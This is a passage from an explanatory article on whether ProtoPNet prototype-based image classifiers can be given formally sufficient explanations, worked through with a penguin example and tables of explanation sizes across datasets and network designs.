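| Prototype | Score in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor's total is 47 and the royal's is 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. A ProtoPNet explanation that shows only the strongest match would point to the royal's beak. But in another photograph the royal's beak might again score 8 while the emperor's beak scores 6 and its neck patch 7. The network would then predict an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115, although the explanation would be identical.

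Adding the neck patch to the explanation solves the problem, even though the patch is evidence for the emperor penguin. If the two strongest scores are 8 and 3, no other prototype can exceed 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the shared back-and-belly prototype both score 3, and the royal's crests score 0. The royal still wins, by 95 to 81. Knowing these two scores, and that they are the highest, is therefore enough to guarantee the prediction.

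Soria and colleagues prove that this check works in general. The explanation sets a lower and an upper limit for every similarity score. Since class scores are weighted sums, the program can find the worst case for the predicted class by choosing the lower or upper limit for each prototype. If the predicted class still outscores every other class, the explanation is sufficient. The program doesn't have to search over images, which would be infeasible for a photograph.

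The limits can also come from geometry. If a cell is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from a second, then the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. One known distance thus limits the cell's similarity to every other prototype. Alternatively, each known distance places the cell on a sphere around a prototype. Where two spheres intersect, the program encloses the intersection in a smaller sphere, and each further distance can shrink this enclosing sphere. Explanations of this kind consist of pairs of a cell and a prototype, so the only locations they contain are in the latent grid.

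The explanations for real networks are much longer than the one for the penguins. The table gives their average sizes for ProtoPNets trained on different kinds of images. The last two columns use the first geometric method, the triangle inequality.

| Images | Prototypes needed, correct predictions | Prototypes needed, wrong predictions | Pairs needed, correct predictions | Pairs needed, wrong predictions |
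|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Cats and dogs | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |

For wrongly classified birds, the explanation had to include all 98,000 pairs of cells and prototypes (49 cells times 2,000 prototypes). Wrong predictions probably need longer explanations because the winning class tends to have a smaller lead. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could signal that the network is uncertain. They concede that explanations with thousands of elements are arguably too large for people to interpret.

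They conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, because showing the ten strongest prototypes usually doesn't guarantee the decision. This is plausible for birds, but explanations for correctly classified cars average 12 prototypes, so many could contain ten or fewer. An explanation also isn't false just because it is insufficient. It may correctly show the strongest matches while leaving out others that the prediction needs.

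The true requirement may be smaller than these numbers. The worst case combines the least favourable limit for every prototype at once, and perhaps no photograph could produce that combination. The proof is still valid, but it may include facts that are needed only to exclude impossible images. The triangle-inequality program removes pairs until no single remaining pair can be removed, so a shorter list may exist.

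The size of an explanation depends heavily on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. On birds, explanations made of the strongest prototypes averaged 314 in size for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's class weights are sparse and never negative, so most prototypes have no effect on a given species' score. It also applies a softmax at each cell, as OPAL does. If one prototype has a share of 0.9 at a cell, all the others together have at most 0.1 there, so a few facts are enough to give tight limits.

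The geometric methods are less practical. Explaining ProtoPNet's classification of one bird with the sphere method took about 41 minutes on average, and both geometric methods timed out on TesNet.

Even a short explanation of this kind, such as "the cell in row 3, column 5 has a similarity of 4.6 to prototype 212", doesn't show the reader the evidence. The reader can't tell which pixels gave the cell its content, or whether prototype 212 represents a beak, a leaf or something with no name. To find out, they would have to look at the prototype's training image and the new photograph, and would again need a heatmap, a box or some other way of mapping cells to pixels.

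The guarantee also does not ensure that a match makes sense to people. It would hold equally for the matches between heads and stomachs that Hoffmann and colleagues produced with faint noise.

Some formal explanations identify a set of pixels that fixes the prediction as long as those pixels keep their values. But finding such a set generally takes a lot of computation, and Soria and colleagues argue that single pixels are the wrong level for human readers. A network with small receptive fields, such as a Proto-BagNet, could offer a compromise. The software could draw each cell in the explanation as a square 33 pixels wide that is certain to contain everything the cell depended on. This would help only if the explanation had few cells, since 671 correctly placed squares would be as hard to read as 671 numbers.
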